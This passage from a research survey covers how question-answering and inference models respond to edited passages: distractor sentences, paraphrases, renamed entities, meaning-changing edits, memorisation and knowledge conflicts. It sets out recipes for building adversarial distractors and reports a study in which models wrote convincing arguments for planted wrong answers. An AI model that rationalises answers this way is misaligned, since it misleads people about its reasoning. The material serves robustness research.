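| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.96% | −2.05% | 2.1 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.39% | −1.16% | – |

For the first three models, HotpotQA's drop is slightly more than twice SQuAD's. Exposure alone predicts a ratio of about two for questions with two supporting sentences and about three for questions with three, so it can explain these results without any further loss from multi-step reasoning. The match may be partly coincidental, because the drops are tiny and many HotpotQA questions do not need both paragraphs, which would lower their exposure. The number of edited sentences also depends on whether the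 revision history supplied a new version of one relevant paragraph or both.

An experimenter could separate the effect of exposure to edits from the difficulty of connecting facts by grouping questions by how many of their necessary sentences had changed. If models failed equally often on HotpotQA and SQuAD questions when exactly one such sentence had changed, the difference between the datasets would come from exposure. If models still failed more often on the HotpotQA questions, that would be better evidence that having to connect facts makes them less robust to edits.

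## Edits aimed at a particular cue

Wikipedia's editors change whatever part of an article interests them, so their revisions disturb a cue only by accident. Researchers can write edits that strengthen, weaken or preserve a chosen cue, then check whether a model's errors change with it. The table shows what four such edits do.

| Edit | Effect on the cues | A solver that uses only cues | A good reader |
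|---|---|---|---|
| Add a distractor sentence | A wrong sentence repeats the question's words and offers an answer of the right type | Often switches to the distractor | Keeps the answer |
| Paraphrase the passage | The passage shares fewer words with the question | Sometimes loses the answer | Keeps the answer |
| Rename the answer | Word overlap, answer type and position stay the same | Returns the new name | Returns the new name |
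| Change the meaning with a few words | Almost every cue stays the same | Keeps the old answer | Changes the answer |

### Distractor sentences

Jia and Liang made their distractors, such as the one about Jeff Dean, in four steps:

1. Change the question's meaning by replacing names, numbers, nouns or adjectives. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
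2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Pay online workers to correct the grammar, and have others reject any sentence that conflicts with the real answer.

The finished sentence goes at the end of the paragraph. The main test, AddSent, tries up to five versions of the sentence and scores the model on its worst answer. A milder test, AddOneSent, adds one version chosen at random.

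On 1,000 SQuAD questions, the average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 with AddSent and to 46.6 with AddOneSent. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 with AddSent and to 89.2 with AddOneSent. AddOneSent gives the fairer comparison, because AddSent takes the worst of several attempts and so also penalises people's random mistakes. With AddOneSent, people lost about 4% of their score and the models lost 38%.

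The models' errors followed the cues in the added sentence. When the four models that Jia and Liang examined most closely switched to a wrong answer, they took it from that sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. An ensemble of BiDAF models did better when the question copied wording from the passage. Of the questions it still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a four-word phrase with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. A strong cue can therefore make a model more robust, because a copied phrase makes the true sentence a closer match to the question, while the added sentence always changes at least one of the question's words.

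Jia and Liang also added meaningless ten-word strings. A search program assembled them from common words and words in the question, keeping the combination that lowered the model's score most. The four models' average score fell from 75.7 to 6.7. When the program could use only common words, the average was 46.1, so the question's words caused much of the drop.

Sugawara and colleagues later measured how much BiDAF's score recovers without the distractor. BiDAF scored 50.4 F1 on all 3,560 questions in their copy of AddSent. For 65.7% of the questions, the answer was still in the sentence most similar to the question. On this subset, BiDAF scored 58.2 with the full passage and 81.1 when shown only that sentence. Removing the other sentences made little difference on the same kind of questions in ordinary SQuAD.

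BiDAF could evidently answer these questions when no other sentence competed with the right one. But a program that chose the sentence sharing the most words with the question would have found the right sentence for the whole subset, so BiDAF was not just counting shared words. Distractors built from the question also place the fake answer close to the question's words, which may have mattered more than the number of shared words.

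In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2020) adapted the method to RACE, the school-exam dataset. They built distractors from the exam's wrong options and inserted two at random places in each passage. In one story, Everett tries to persuade Mr Hanson to fund a skateboard park. An added sentence, which has nothing to do with Everett, reads "Zimmerman was trying to dissuade Mr. Morrison to build an art centre for children".

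| RACE accuracy | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 68.5% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 86.0% |
| With two distractors | 25.5% | 54.1% | 62.3% | 69.2% |
| Retention above chance | 1% | 53% | 64% | 72% |

BERT did no better than guessing after the edits, while ALBERT, one of its successors, kept most of its advantage over guessing. Paid annotators answered 89.8% of a sample of 50 edited questions correctly. More of RACE's questions than SQuAD's require combining information from several sentences, yet adding irrelevant sentences greatly reduced model performance on both datasets. Adversarial paragraphs also greatly reduced performance on HotpotQA, but the models and distractors differed too much across these tests to rank the three datasets by robustness.

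Inserted sentences can look out of place, so *DuReader_robust* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses misleading passages that occur naturally in Chinese web pages. One page explains that people used to think the string around rice dumplings came from hemp leaves, but that it comes from palm trees. BERT answered "hemp" when asked where the string comes from. It scored 38.4 F1 on about 800 such questions, compared with 80.9 on the ordinary test.

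That gap overstates the problem, because Tang and colleagues kept only questions that one of two other models had answered incorrectly. The pattern within the set is better evidence. The two smaller models scored lower the more words the trap shared with the question, as one would expect if they were matching words.

### Paraphrased passages

Paraphrasing should hurt a model that depends on word overlap, but a program that paraphrases a whole passage can easily change its meaning. The largest reported drops come from Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2023), in *Are Machine Reading Comprehension Systems Robust to Context Paraphrasing?* They built a set of 158 SQuAD questions as follows:

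1. Translate each passage into another language and back, and keep the questions whose answers still appear in it. They did this with twelve languages.
2. Keep the cases in which RoBERTa-large answered correctly before the paraphrase and wrongly after it.
3. Use GPT-3.5 to select the cases that a person could probably still answer, drawing on five of the languages.
4. Where several paraphrases of one passage remain, keep only one.

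On this set, RoBERTa-large lost 85% of its F1 score, and five other models lost between 41.5% and 50.2%. Before the selection in step 2, RoBERTa-large had lost 1.6% with Spanish as the intermediate language and 20.1% with Hindi. For six of the twelve languages, the loss was under 2.5%.

The set contains only questions that RoBERTa-large failed, so its 85% loss is a result of the selection. As with the Wikipedia challenge sets, the other models' losses show that they share weaknesses with RoBERTa-large, but do not measure how often an edit causes an error.

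Step 3 also let through questions that were no longer fair. When people checked 247 of RoBERTa-large's failures, they judged only 53 suitable, meaning a person could answer correctly from the paraphrase. GPT-3.5 was correct on 69% of the cases it labelled suitable. At that rate, about 49 of the final 158 questions would be unsuitable. If DeBERTa failed all of them, they would account for up to 29 of the 44 points it lost.

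A valid paraphrase can make a question harder. One passage says that David Tappan died in 1803 and that Joseph Willard "died a year later, in 1804". The paraphrase still says that Willard died a year later, but gives 1804 as the date of the dispute over their successors. When asked when Willard died, RoBERTa-large changed its answer from 1804 to 1803. The edit moved the answer away from the word "died", but it also required the reader to add a year to 1803, so the surface-cue and reasoning explanations both predict the error.

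Other experiments suggest that it matters which sentence changes. Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2021), in *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension*, paraphrased every sentence except those containing the answer. BERT's errors rose only from 1,732 to 1,766 on SQuAD and from 6,089 to 6,120 on TriviaQA. In a sample of the paraphrased SQuAD passages, 83% kept their meaning.

They then looked for the five words in each passage whose removal most affected the model's confidence, and had the paraphrasing program avoid those words. Many of them were words from the question. On 1,000 SQuAD questions, F1 fell from 89.96 to 84.55, a relative drop of 6%. This supports the word-overlap account, but some of the paraphrases also removed evidence. In one football report, Demaryius Thomas "led the team with 105 receptions for 1,304 yards". The question asks who led the team with 105 receptions,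 but the paraphrase omits the receptions.

Si and colleagues had the same trouble when they paraphrased text in RACE. They used a program that rewrites sentences to fit a given grammatical pattern, and the four models lost between 13% and 15% of their accuracy. But annotators found 15 of 50 sampled questions unanswerable, 13 of them because key information was missing, so Si and colleagues left paraphrases out of their benchmark, AdvRACE.

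The unanswerable questions could explain the whole drop. If 30% of the questions had become unanswerable and ALBERT had guessed on those, its accuracy would have fallen by about 18 points, more than the 12.3 points it actually lost. The same calculation also overestimates the loss for the other three models.

Rewording a passage can also raise scores. Lee, Oh and Thorne (2023), in *Knowledge Corpus Error in Question Answering*, had GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude rewrite the correct passages for four datasets, then had both models answer from the originals and the rewrites. Average scores rose by 4.8 points on HotpotQA and by 8.0 on StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions require unstated steps, but fell by 7.0 on the science dataset QASC. For Natural Questions, which consists of Google searches, the paper reports an average gain of 3.1 points, although the scores it lists imply 5.7.

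These gains do not show that multi-hop questions are robust to paraphrase, because the models saw the question before they rewrote the passage. They could drop irrelevant details and do some of the reasoning in advance. One question is whether Bruce Lee missed his university's 1964 graduation. The original passage says he dropped out early that year, and Claude's rewrite adds that he probably did not attend the ceremony, which is the answer. On QASC, the rewriting models also saw the wrong options, and some of their passages included distracting material about those options.

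### Renamed answers

Replacing a name throughout a passage leaves the surrounding sentences intact. A careful reader should return the new name, and so should a solver that combines word overlap with answer type. Only a solver that relies on what it already associates with the old name fails.

In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tested models on five datasets by changing names. They selected questions whose answers contained the name of a person, organisation or place, and replaced that name throughout the passage, question and answer key. The new names came from other answers in the test set or from databases of real names, or were made of random letters.

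| BERT, exact match | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 81.2 | 64.4 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 73.4 |
| Names from other answers | 78.7 | 62.0 | 56.8 | 53.6 | 59.0 |
| Real-world names | 78.8 | 62.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| Random letters | 76.9 | 59.0 | 49.5 | 23.6 | 25.4 |
| Relative change, real-world names | −3.0% | −3.6% | −8.5% | −27.8% | −31.3% |

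SQuAD and TriviaQA are both extractive, yet TriviaQA's relative drop is about ten times as large. Yan and colleagues suggest an explanation other than cues and reasoning, based on how the datasets' passages were collected. In SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, people marked the answer in a passage that supports it. In TriviaQA and SearchQA, a program paired each question with text that contained the answer's words, whether or not the text supported the answer.

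Suppose a training question asks for a British author and the answer is Jack Higgins. If the passage mentions Higgins without saying that he is British or an author, reading it carefully does not help. The model can still make fewer errors by learning that Higgins is a British author, or simply that his name tends to be the answer to such questions. Both strategies fail when his name is replaced with a new one.

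Yan and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since their evidence is a correlation across five datasets. The test questions may also explain the drop, because the same automatic matching produced them and some of their passages must therefore lack the evidence too. A model could answer those questions from memory before the renaming, but afterwards even a perfect reader could not. Testing a SQuAD-trained model on the renamed TriviaQA questions would help separate the two effects, as would using only passages that people had checked for evidence.

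Unfamiliar names account for part of the loss. BERT's score on TriviaQA fell by 14.4 points even when the new names came from other answers in the test set and were no stranger than the originals. It fell a further 8.6 points with real-world names from outside the dataset, and another 25.0 with random letters. SpanBERT, a version of BERT trained to restore whole missing phrases, still scored 51.9 on TriviaQA with random letters, about twice BERT's score. Larger versions of the models were generally no more robust than smaller ones.

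The account based on training passages does not explain why HotpotQA's relative drop is nearly three times SQuAD's, since people marked the answers in both. Place names caused much of HotpotQA's loss. BERT lost 11.9 points on HotpotQA when the answer was a place, compared with 2.3 when it was a person. Yan and colleagues suggest that models are worse at handling new place names because they see fewer different ones in training.

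### Changes of meaning

Changing "curled in" to "almost curled in" in a sentence about a 26-metre goal means the footballer didn't score, but the sentence still contains the player's name, the distance and the word "goal". A solver that looks for the largest distance near "goal" will still name the player, so keeping the old answer after the edit is a sign that a solver relies on this cue.

Schlegel and colleagues ran their test on 4,200 football reports. A model's score is the share of altered reports it answered correctly, counting only those whose original and control versions it also answered correctly.

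Twelve models were trained on SQuAD, HotpotQA, NewsQA and DROP separately and all tested on the same reports, so any difference in scores between the datasets comes from the training. Scores averaged 18% after training on SQuAD, 17% on NewsQA, and 20% on both HotpotQA and DROP. Random guessing scored 5%. People answered 87% correctly on a sample of the altered reports.

In 82% of the failures, the model gave the old answer. If the added words had merely confused the models, more of the errors would have been other names. The averages differ by at most three points between datasets, much less than the rise from 14% for the smallest version of ALBERT to 27% for the largest. Schlegel and colleagues still infer from the averages that training on harder questions helps a little.

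The training questions could usually be answered without taking account of words such as "almost". Adverbs of this kind were the hardest for the models, although such expressions appeared in 5% of SQuAD's training passages and 22% of NewsQA's. Schlegel and colleagues examined 647 questions whose answers were close to one of these expressions, and the expression changed the correct answer in only one. When they trained BERT on 12,000 pairs of original and altered reports, it scored 98%, partly by learning regularities in how the program wrote the reports.

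Experts can make similar edits by hand. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), researchers familiar with each dataset made small changes to test questions or passages, usually ones that changed the correct answer, to produce groups of variants called contrast sets. For example, one passage describes Tom as "a dissolute alcoholic", so "every other night" is a likely answer to how often he drinks. The edited passage says he "keeps very healthy habits", which makes that answer unlikely. The researchers chose the edits without looking for a model's failures, so their figures do not have the selection problem of the paraphrased set.

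| Dataset | What it tests | Original score | Edited score | Every version correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Counting, sorting and arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| Quoref | Working out whom or what a phrase refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9% |
| ROPES | Applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6% |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |
| MC-TACO | Commonsense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0% |

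Gardner and colleagues warn against comparing the rows directly, because the models, scoring rules and edits all differ. Harder questions do not fully explain the drops, at least on the two of these datasets where people were also tested. Human scores fell from 95.2 to 88.4 on Quoref and from 76.0 to 73.0 on ROPES.

Many DROP questions ask which of two events came first, and passages usually present the events in the order they happened, which gives a model a position cue. Some edits broke this cue by changing the order of events or their dates. Others kept the passage but added a reasoning step to the question. The model scored 47.3 F1 on the first kind and 67.5 on the second. Breaking the cue apparently lowered the score more than adding a reasoning step did, although the original questions in the two groups may not have been equally hard.

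*Break, Perturb, Build* (Geva, Wolfson and Berant, 2021) edits questions automatically and leaves the passages unchanged. Its program splits a question into steps, changes or removes one, and works out the new answer. Scores of models designed for each dataset fell by 34% on DROP and 39% on HotpotQA. Most of HotpotQA's drop came from new yes/no questions, on which the model lost 80 to 90 points. Yes/no questions make up less than a tenth of HotpotQA, so part of that loss reflects an unfamiliar format.

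Removing a step should make a question easier, but the DROP model lost almost 50 points on the shortened questions, so it had probably not been answering the originals step by step. The HotpotQA model did well on the shortened questions, perhaps because HotpotQA's training data includes single-step questions. UnifiedQA, which was trained on many datasets, did at least as well on them as on the originals.

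### Retraining on edited examples

If a model fails on edited passages because it uses a cue, training it on similar passages might teach it to read more carefully, but it can also teach it to recognise the edit. After Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on passages with distractors, its score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distractor from the end of the paragraph to the start and changed the fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject certain names.

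Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, varied both the distractor's position and the fake answers during training. This removes those two cues, but a model may learn others. Si and colleagues also varied the distractor's position in RACE. Training on their distractors raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the edited passages from 62.3% to 88.0%, higher than its 82.1% on the unedited ones.

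They then added a sentence to the passages that combined the question with its correct option, which should make the answer easier to find. The original RoBERTa scored 95.8% on these passages, while the retrained one scored 19.7%, worse than guessing, because retraining had taught it to avoid whichever option the added sentence supported.

Geva and colleagues' automatic edits had a similarly narrow effect. Training on them raised the HotpotQA model's score on edited questions from 49.9 to 81.9 F1. For DROP, Geva and colleagues also tested a retrained model on Gardner and colleagues' handwritten edits, where its score rose only from 60.4 to 61.1.

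## Cues, memory and reasoning in large language models

BERT can answer a SQuAD question only by selecting words from the passage. A large language model writes its own answer, and it has usually been trained on a large share of the public web, which may include the answer or the question itself. Memory is therefore another explanation of robustness, besides surface cues and reasoning. A model that learned in training why rain falls can answer "gravity" to SQuAD's question about precipitation however the paragraph is edited.

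Stored knowledge about a subject such as gravity helps a model answer any question on it, including new ones, while remembered test questions help only on the published test. Researchers can therefore tell the two apart by writing new questions.

### Test data on the web

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for exact matches in 46 terabytes of text, most of it from the web, and used it to look for test entries from 24 benchmarks. They cut each entry into overlapping 50-character strings and counted it as contaminated if at least 80% of the strings appeared in the text. Of 1,000 SQuAD entries, 2.8% were contaminated by this measure in a collection from 2020 and 40.1% in a larger, later one. In two snapshots of the web from early 2025, the figures were 2.7% and 33.0%.

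For reading tasks, the search covered only the passages, not the questions or answers. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a match may mean only that the collection includes the article. A model trained on that article could have learned the facts without seeing the test. None of the 1,000 HellaSwag entries matched in any of these collections. This is weak evidence against the idea that models can often answer HellaSwag without the context because they memorised the questions, since an exact search misses reformatted copies.

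Benchmark designers can check for memorisation before release. *RECON* (2026) started with 1,604 questions about long case files. It gave each question to three models without the files, told them to abstain if unsure, and removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two models answered correctly. But a model that has memorised a question may still answer it wrongly. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, found that models did worse on the multiple-choice questions they had memorised than on the others.

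### Sentence pairs without nouns

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, published in November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis test memory and surface cues against each other. Their main task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise ("entailment"), contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Given the premise "Ellen Marsh designed the bridge at Carrow", the hypothesis "Nobody designed the bridge" is a contradiction and "Marsh designed several bridges" is neutral.

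They used two datasets, MNLI and ANLI. MNLI's hypotheses come from paid writers, who tended to use words such as "no" and "never" in contradictions, so part of the text can reveal the answer, as the answer options can in some commonsense datasets. ANLI's writers had to fool strong models, which left fewer such cues. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses labelled 54.3% of MNLI items and 42% to 43% of ANLI items correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

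Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all the nouns from both sentences and measured retention above chance:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is the score on intact text, s_pert is the score on edited text, and c is the score from guessing. An R of 100 means no loss, and an R of 0 means that the model has dropped to guessing. RoBERTa, trained on MNLI, fell from 87.8% to 72.8%:

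R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) = 100 × 39.5 / 54.5 ≈ 72

RoBERTa thus lost 17% of its score but 28% of its lead over guessing. BoolQ's drops also grow after this correction. R is less reliable when a model's original score is close to the guessing level. A one-point change in the edited score moves R by about 2 for a model that starts at 88.8% and by more than 5 for one that starts at 51.4%.

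Damaged text also makes models favour one label. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI items, up from 52%. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each label's average score over all items before picking the label with the highest score. This cancels a constant preference without using the correct answers. DeepSeek kept 22% of its lead over guessing by raw accuracy and 49% by this centred accuracy. Yes/no and multiple-choice reading tests may have the same problem, in which case part of a drop in accuracy would come from a shift towards one answer.

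| Lead over guessing kept without nouns | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained for the task | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 (raw accuracy) | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (raw accuracy, reasons before answering) | 43% | 38% |

The share a system kept depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every system that answers directly kept a larger share on MNLI (36% to 72%, or 36% to 70% without RoBERTa) than on ANLI (14% to 29%). The two OLMo models, which trained on the same data, kept almost equal shares on MNLI, so model size made little difference.

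Grok 4.7 is the only model that reasoned before answering, and it kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. This result is not enough to show that reasoning models in general behave this way, because it comes from one model tested on 400 items per task, and the model's answer scores were not available for centring.

### Memory as an explanation of the gap

MNLI is old and widely copied, so models might keep more of their performance on it because they remember it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of exposure in three ways:

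- They hid a word that appeared nowhere else in the item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. It succeeded on 29% of MNLI items and on 27% to 34% in the three rounds of ANLI.
- They measured how probable a model found the least likely words in each item. OLMo 3 32B found those in ANLI's first two rounds the most predictable, probably because their premises come from Wikipedia.
- They searched an earlier OLMo model's public training data for 13-word sequences from each item. They found 21% of MNLI's premises, compared with 72% and 71% in ANLI's first two rounds. Long hypotheses were rare for both datasets, at 1% to 4%.

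None of these measures suggests that models had seen more of MNLI than of ANLI. The researchers also compared items whose premises were in the training data with items whose premises were not, across four models, four test sets and five edits. Only 7 of the 80 differences were statistically distinguishable from zero, compared with about 4 expected by chance, and those 7 went in both directions.

Surface cues fit the results better, at least for some models. The researchers called an MNLI item easy if the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled it correctly. With nouns removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones, and the smaller OLMo lost 4.0 points less. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removed "not", "never", adjectives and most other words, the two OLMo models and Qwen lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on easy items than on hard ones. But the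 models that companies host themselves did not follow this pattern. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items when nouns were removed, so those models could still have memorised MNLI.

To rule it out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items, most with premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Two models that were not being tested wrote hypotheses in two styles, one following MNLI's instructions and the other avoiding its known cues. Volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only those on which the labels agreed. This left 168 items in the MNLI style and 148 written to avoid its known cues. The other 52 were pairs of sentences from different versions of the same Wikipedia article.

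| Lead over guessing kept | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
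| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | – | – |

With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items. With only nouns and verbs left, the order reversed in all seven models tested. Memory cannot explain either result, because the models could not have remembered these items. Some of the differences are small, such as DeepSeek's four points. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, which might explain why removing nouns reduced performance more on those items, but does not obviously explain the reversal.

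The models scored between 93% and 98% on intact cue-free items, so they could draw the right inference when the known cues were missing. A model's success on damaged MNLI items shows that MNLI has cues, but not that the model cannot reason without them.

The study is limited as evidence about reading comprehension because most of it concerns pairs of sentences, and it did not compare extractive datasets with multi-hop ones. Most new items also had only one human label, each from a volunteer who was not a native English speaker.

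### Questions that need no passage

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis included one task with passages, BioASQ, which has 1,519 yes/no questions about biomedicine, each with evidence from research papers. They edited the evidence but not the questions. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model rates "yes" as more likely for a random question whose answer is yes than for one whose answer is no. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

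When given no evidence, five models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage over guessing. The questions' wording does not seem to explain this, because a classifier that saw only the questions did no better on recent tests than always giving the more common answer. The researchers also found no sign of memorisation. On a separate set of factual questions, the models kept about as much of their performance on questions newer than their training data as on older ones. Biomedical knowledge is the most likely explanation for the models' performance without evidence.

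GPT-4o's AUC was only about five points higher with the evidence than without it. Unless an edit misleads the model, it can therefore lower the score only slightly, whether the questions are simple or need several steps of reasoning. Comparing the effects of edits across datasets thus requires each model's score without the passage as well as its score from guessing.

### Passages that contradict stored knowledge

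A model that answers from memory should fail when the passage contradicts what it learned in training. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues tested this in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) by replacing the answer throughout a passage, much as in the entity-renaming experiments. One passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. After they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", their model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

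They took the questions that a model had answered correctly before the edit and calculated a memorisation ratio:

M = p_old / (p_old + p_new)

Here p_old is the share of edited questions on which the model gives the old answer, and p_new is the share on which it gives the new one. If the model gives the old answer on 20% of questions, the new one on 50% and some other answer on 30%, M is 20 / 70, or about 29%. M leaves out the other answers, so a low M does not mean that the model read the passage correctly.

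T5, a model that writes its own answers, was trained on Natural Questions. Its ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers had appeared in that training, but only 1.5% on the others. The answers it recalled from memory therefore seem to have come mostly from the dataset's own training questions. Larger versions relied on memory more. On answers seen in training, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. At the largest sizes, it also rose on unseen answers.

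The ratio was close to zero for a version of RoBERTa that copies its answer from the passage. It could not return "Germany" because the word was no longer in the passage, but it still gave some other wrong answer at least 15% of the time. How a model answers can therefore change its apparent robustness to this edit, even on the same questions.

T5 relied more on memory when Longpre and colleagues trained it on less relevant passages, which often did not contain the answer. This supports Yan and colleagues' suggestion that TriviaQA's large drops occur because training on unreliable passages leads a model to associate questions with names. Adding edited passages to the training data reduced the memorisation ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. It also raised exact match on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers from 32.9% to 40.0%, so the models had not merely learned to recognise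 the edit.

Later studies disagree widely about how often models follow a contradictory passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts Longpre and colleagues' name-swap experiment, in which models kept their stored answer 47% of the time, with a 2024 study in which models followed fluent contradictory text 96% of the time. It attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. A passage with one swapped name still contains many details that fit the old answer, such as the date the US entered the war.

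*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) supports this explanation by comparing bare false statements with coherent passages that make the same claims. All 31 models tested were more likely to give the false answer when they read the passage. The median rise in probability was 0.19, with a range of 0.01 to 0.57. An experimenter who changes a single word may therefore find more reliance on memory than one who rewrites the whole passage, even with the same model and questions.

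Whether a model should follow the passage depends on the task. *Task Matters* (2025) found that adding an explanation to a false claim made models follow the text more, which hurt their performance on questions that required their own knowledge. Repeating the claim helped on questions about the passage. The remaining errors tended to be answers that appeared often in the text, which suggests that large models use frequency as a surface cue. According to *Three Regimes*, GPT-5.2 fell from 89.2% to 33.7% on knowledge tasks when a plausible passage contradicted the right answer.

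Models have more trouble when they must combine a contradictory passage with stored knowledge. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), models scored between 60% and 75% when the text added a new fact, and close to the 50% baseline when it contradicted a stored one. Further training raised the first score to about 90% but barely changed the second. Commonsense questions and some multi-hop questions require combining the text with stored knowledge, while most SQuAD questions require only copying an answer from the passage. An edit that contradicts common knowledge could therefore hurt performance more on reasoning datasets, partly because it conflicts with the model's stored knowledge.

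Researchers could test the role of memory with invented facts, which no model can remember. But *MemoReason* (2026) points out that some studies compare an invented dataset with a different factual one, so a gap in scores may only mean that one has harder questions. Even rewriting the same passages around invented facts can change where the evidence appears or what reasoning the answer requires.

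### Reasoning before answering

A model that writes out its reasoning may still take its answer from memory. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, tested this on multiple-choice questions without passages. They added a misleading hint to a model's written reasoning, such as a claim that an expert favours option B, or trained the model to memorise a wrong answer. Each method changed final answers in every setting they tested. When they combined a hint and a memorised answer that favoured different options, some final answers followed the hint and others followed the memorised answer.

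Planted memories had less effect on larger models and on questions about mathematics and logic. They had more effect on models trained to imitate another model's written reasoning than on models trained by rewarding correct answers. The models trained by imitation also more often wrote plausible arguments for the planted answer. A good explanation from such a model after a passage edit is therefore only weak evidence that the model used the passage.

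*Beyond Surface Forms* (Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) tested seven models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on edited logic problems in which all the necessary information is in the text. A typical edit changes "to the right of" to "to the left of" in a clue about the order of books on a shelf. This changes the clue's meaning, but the edit was kept only if a solver program confirmed that the final answer stayed the same.

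Average accuracy hardly changed. On FOLIO, a set of formal logic problems, Gemma 3 27B scored 81.2% before the edits and 82.1% after two. But 27% of its answers switched between right and wrong on the problems that allowed two edits. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only about 26 such problems, so the exact rate is uncertain. The accuracy figure reused the original answer for all the other problems, which also made the changes harder to see in the average.

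Using more computation per answer made the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, much more consistent. On FOLIO, the share of its answers that switched after one edit fell from 41% to 3%. This does not show that the model became more accurate, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer never switches. The extra computation made Qwen3 4B less consistent on the ordering problems, where the share of its answers that switched after two edits rose from 2.8% to 10.3%.

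On FOLIO, edits that changed the correct answer lowered the scores of six of the seven models by 16 to 29 points, while single edits that kept the answer moved scores by less than six points in either direction. The models gave the original answer to between 16% and 42% of the altered problems. Thatikonda and colleagues see this as a possible sign that the models remembered the answers. But FOLIO has only three possible answers, so about half of random mistakes would match the original answer.

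Reasoning helps more clearly when a task consists of many small searches. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) asked models to count up to 20 target items in a passage, with and without reasoning first. In one comparison, reasoning raised accuracy from 40% to 100% on passages of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but only from 3.3% to 33.3% on passages of 20,000. The model still has to find each item, and it has more chances to miss one in a long passage. If the same holds for reading-comprehension datasets, reasoning should help with DROP's counting questions, but HotpotQA's long passages should remain a disadvantage.

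### Single tries and consistent answers

Even the best current models make occasional mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when models had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

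A fall of this size could occur without any special weakness to rewording, because a model that is right 97% of the time on each independent try gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions also came from ideas that at least one of five models had failed at least once, so they probably produce more errors than ordinary simple questions. Images accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on them than on text.

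Occasional errors can distort the measured effect of passage edits, because a model may change its answer even when the passage is unchanged. If an edit changes 5% of a model's answers, but asking again about the original passage changes 3%, most of the edit's apparent effect could be ordinary variation. Experimenters can measure this variation by running the original passages several times. They need to do so for each dataset, since a model may be less consistent on long multi-hop questions than on short extractive ones.
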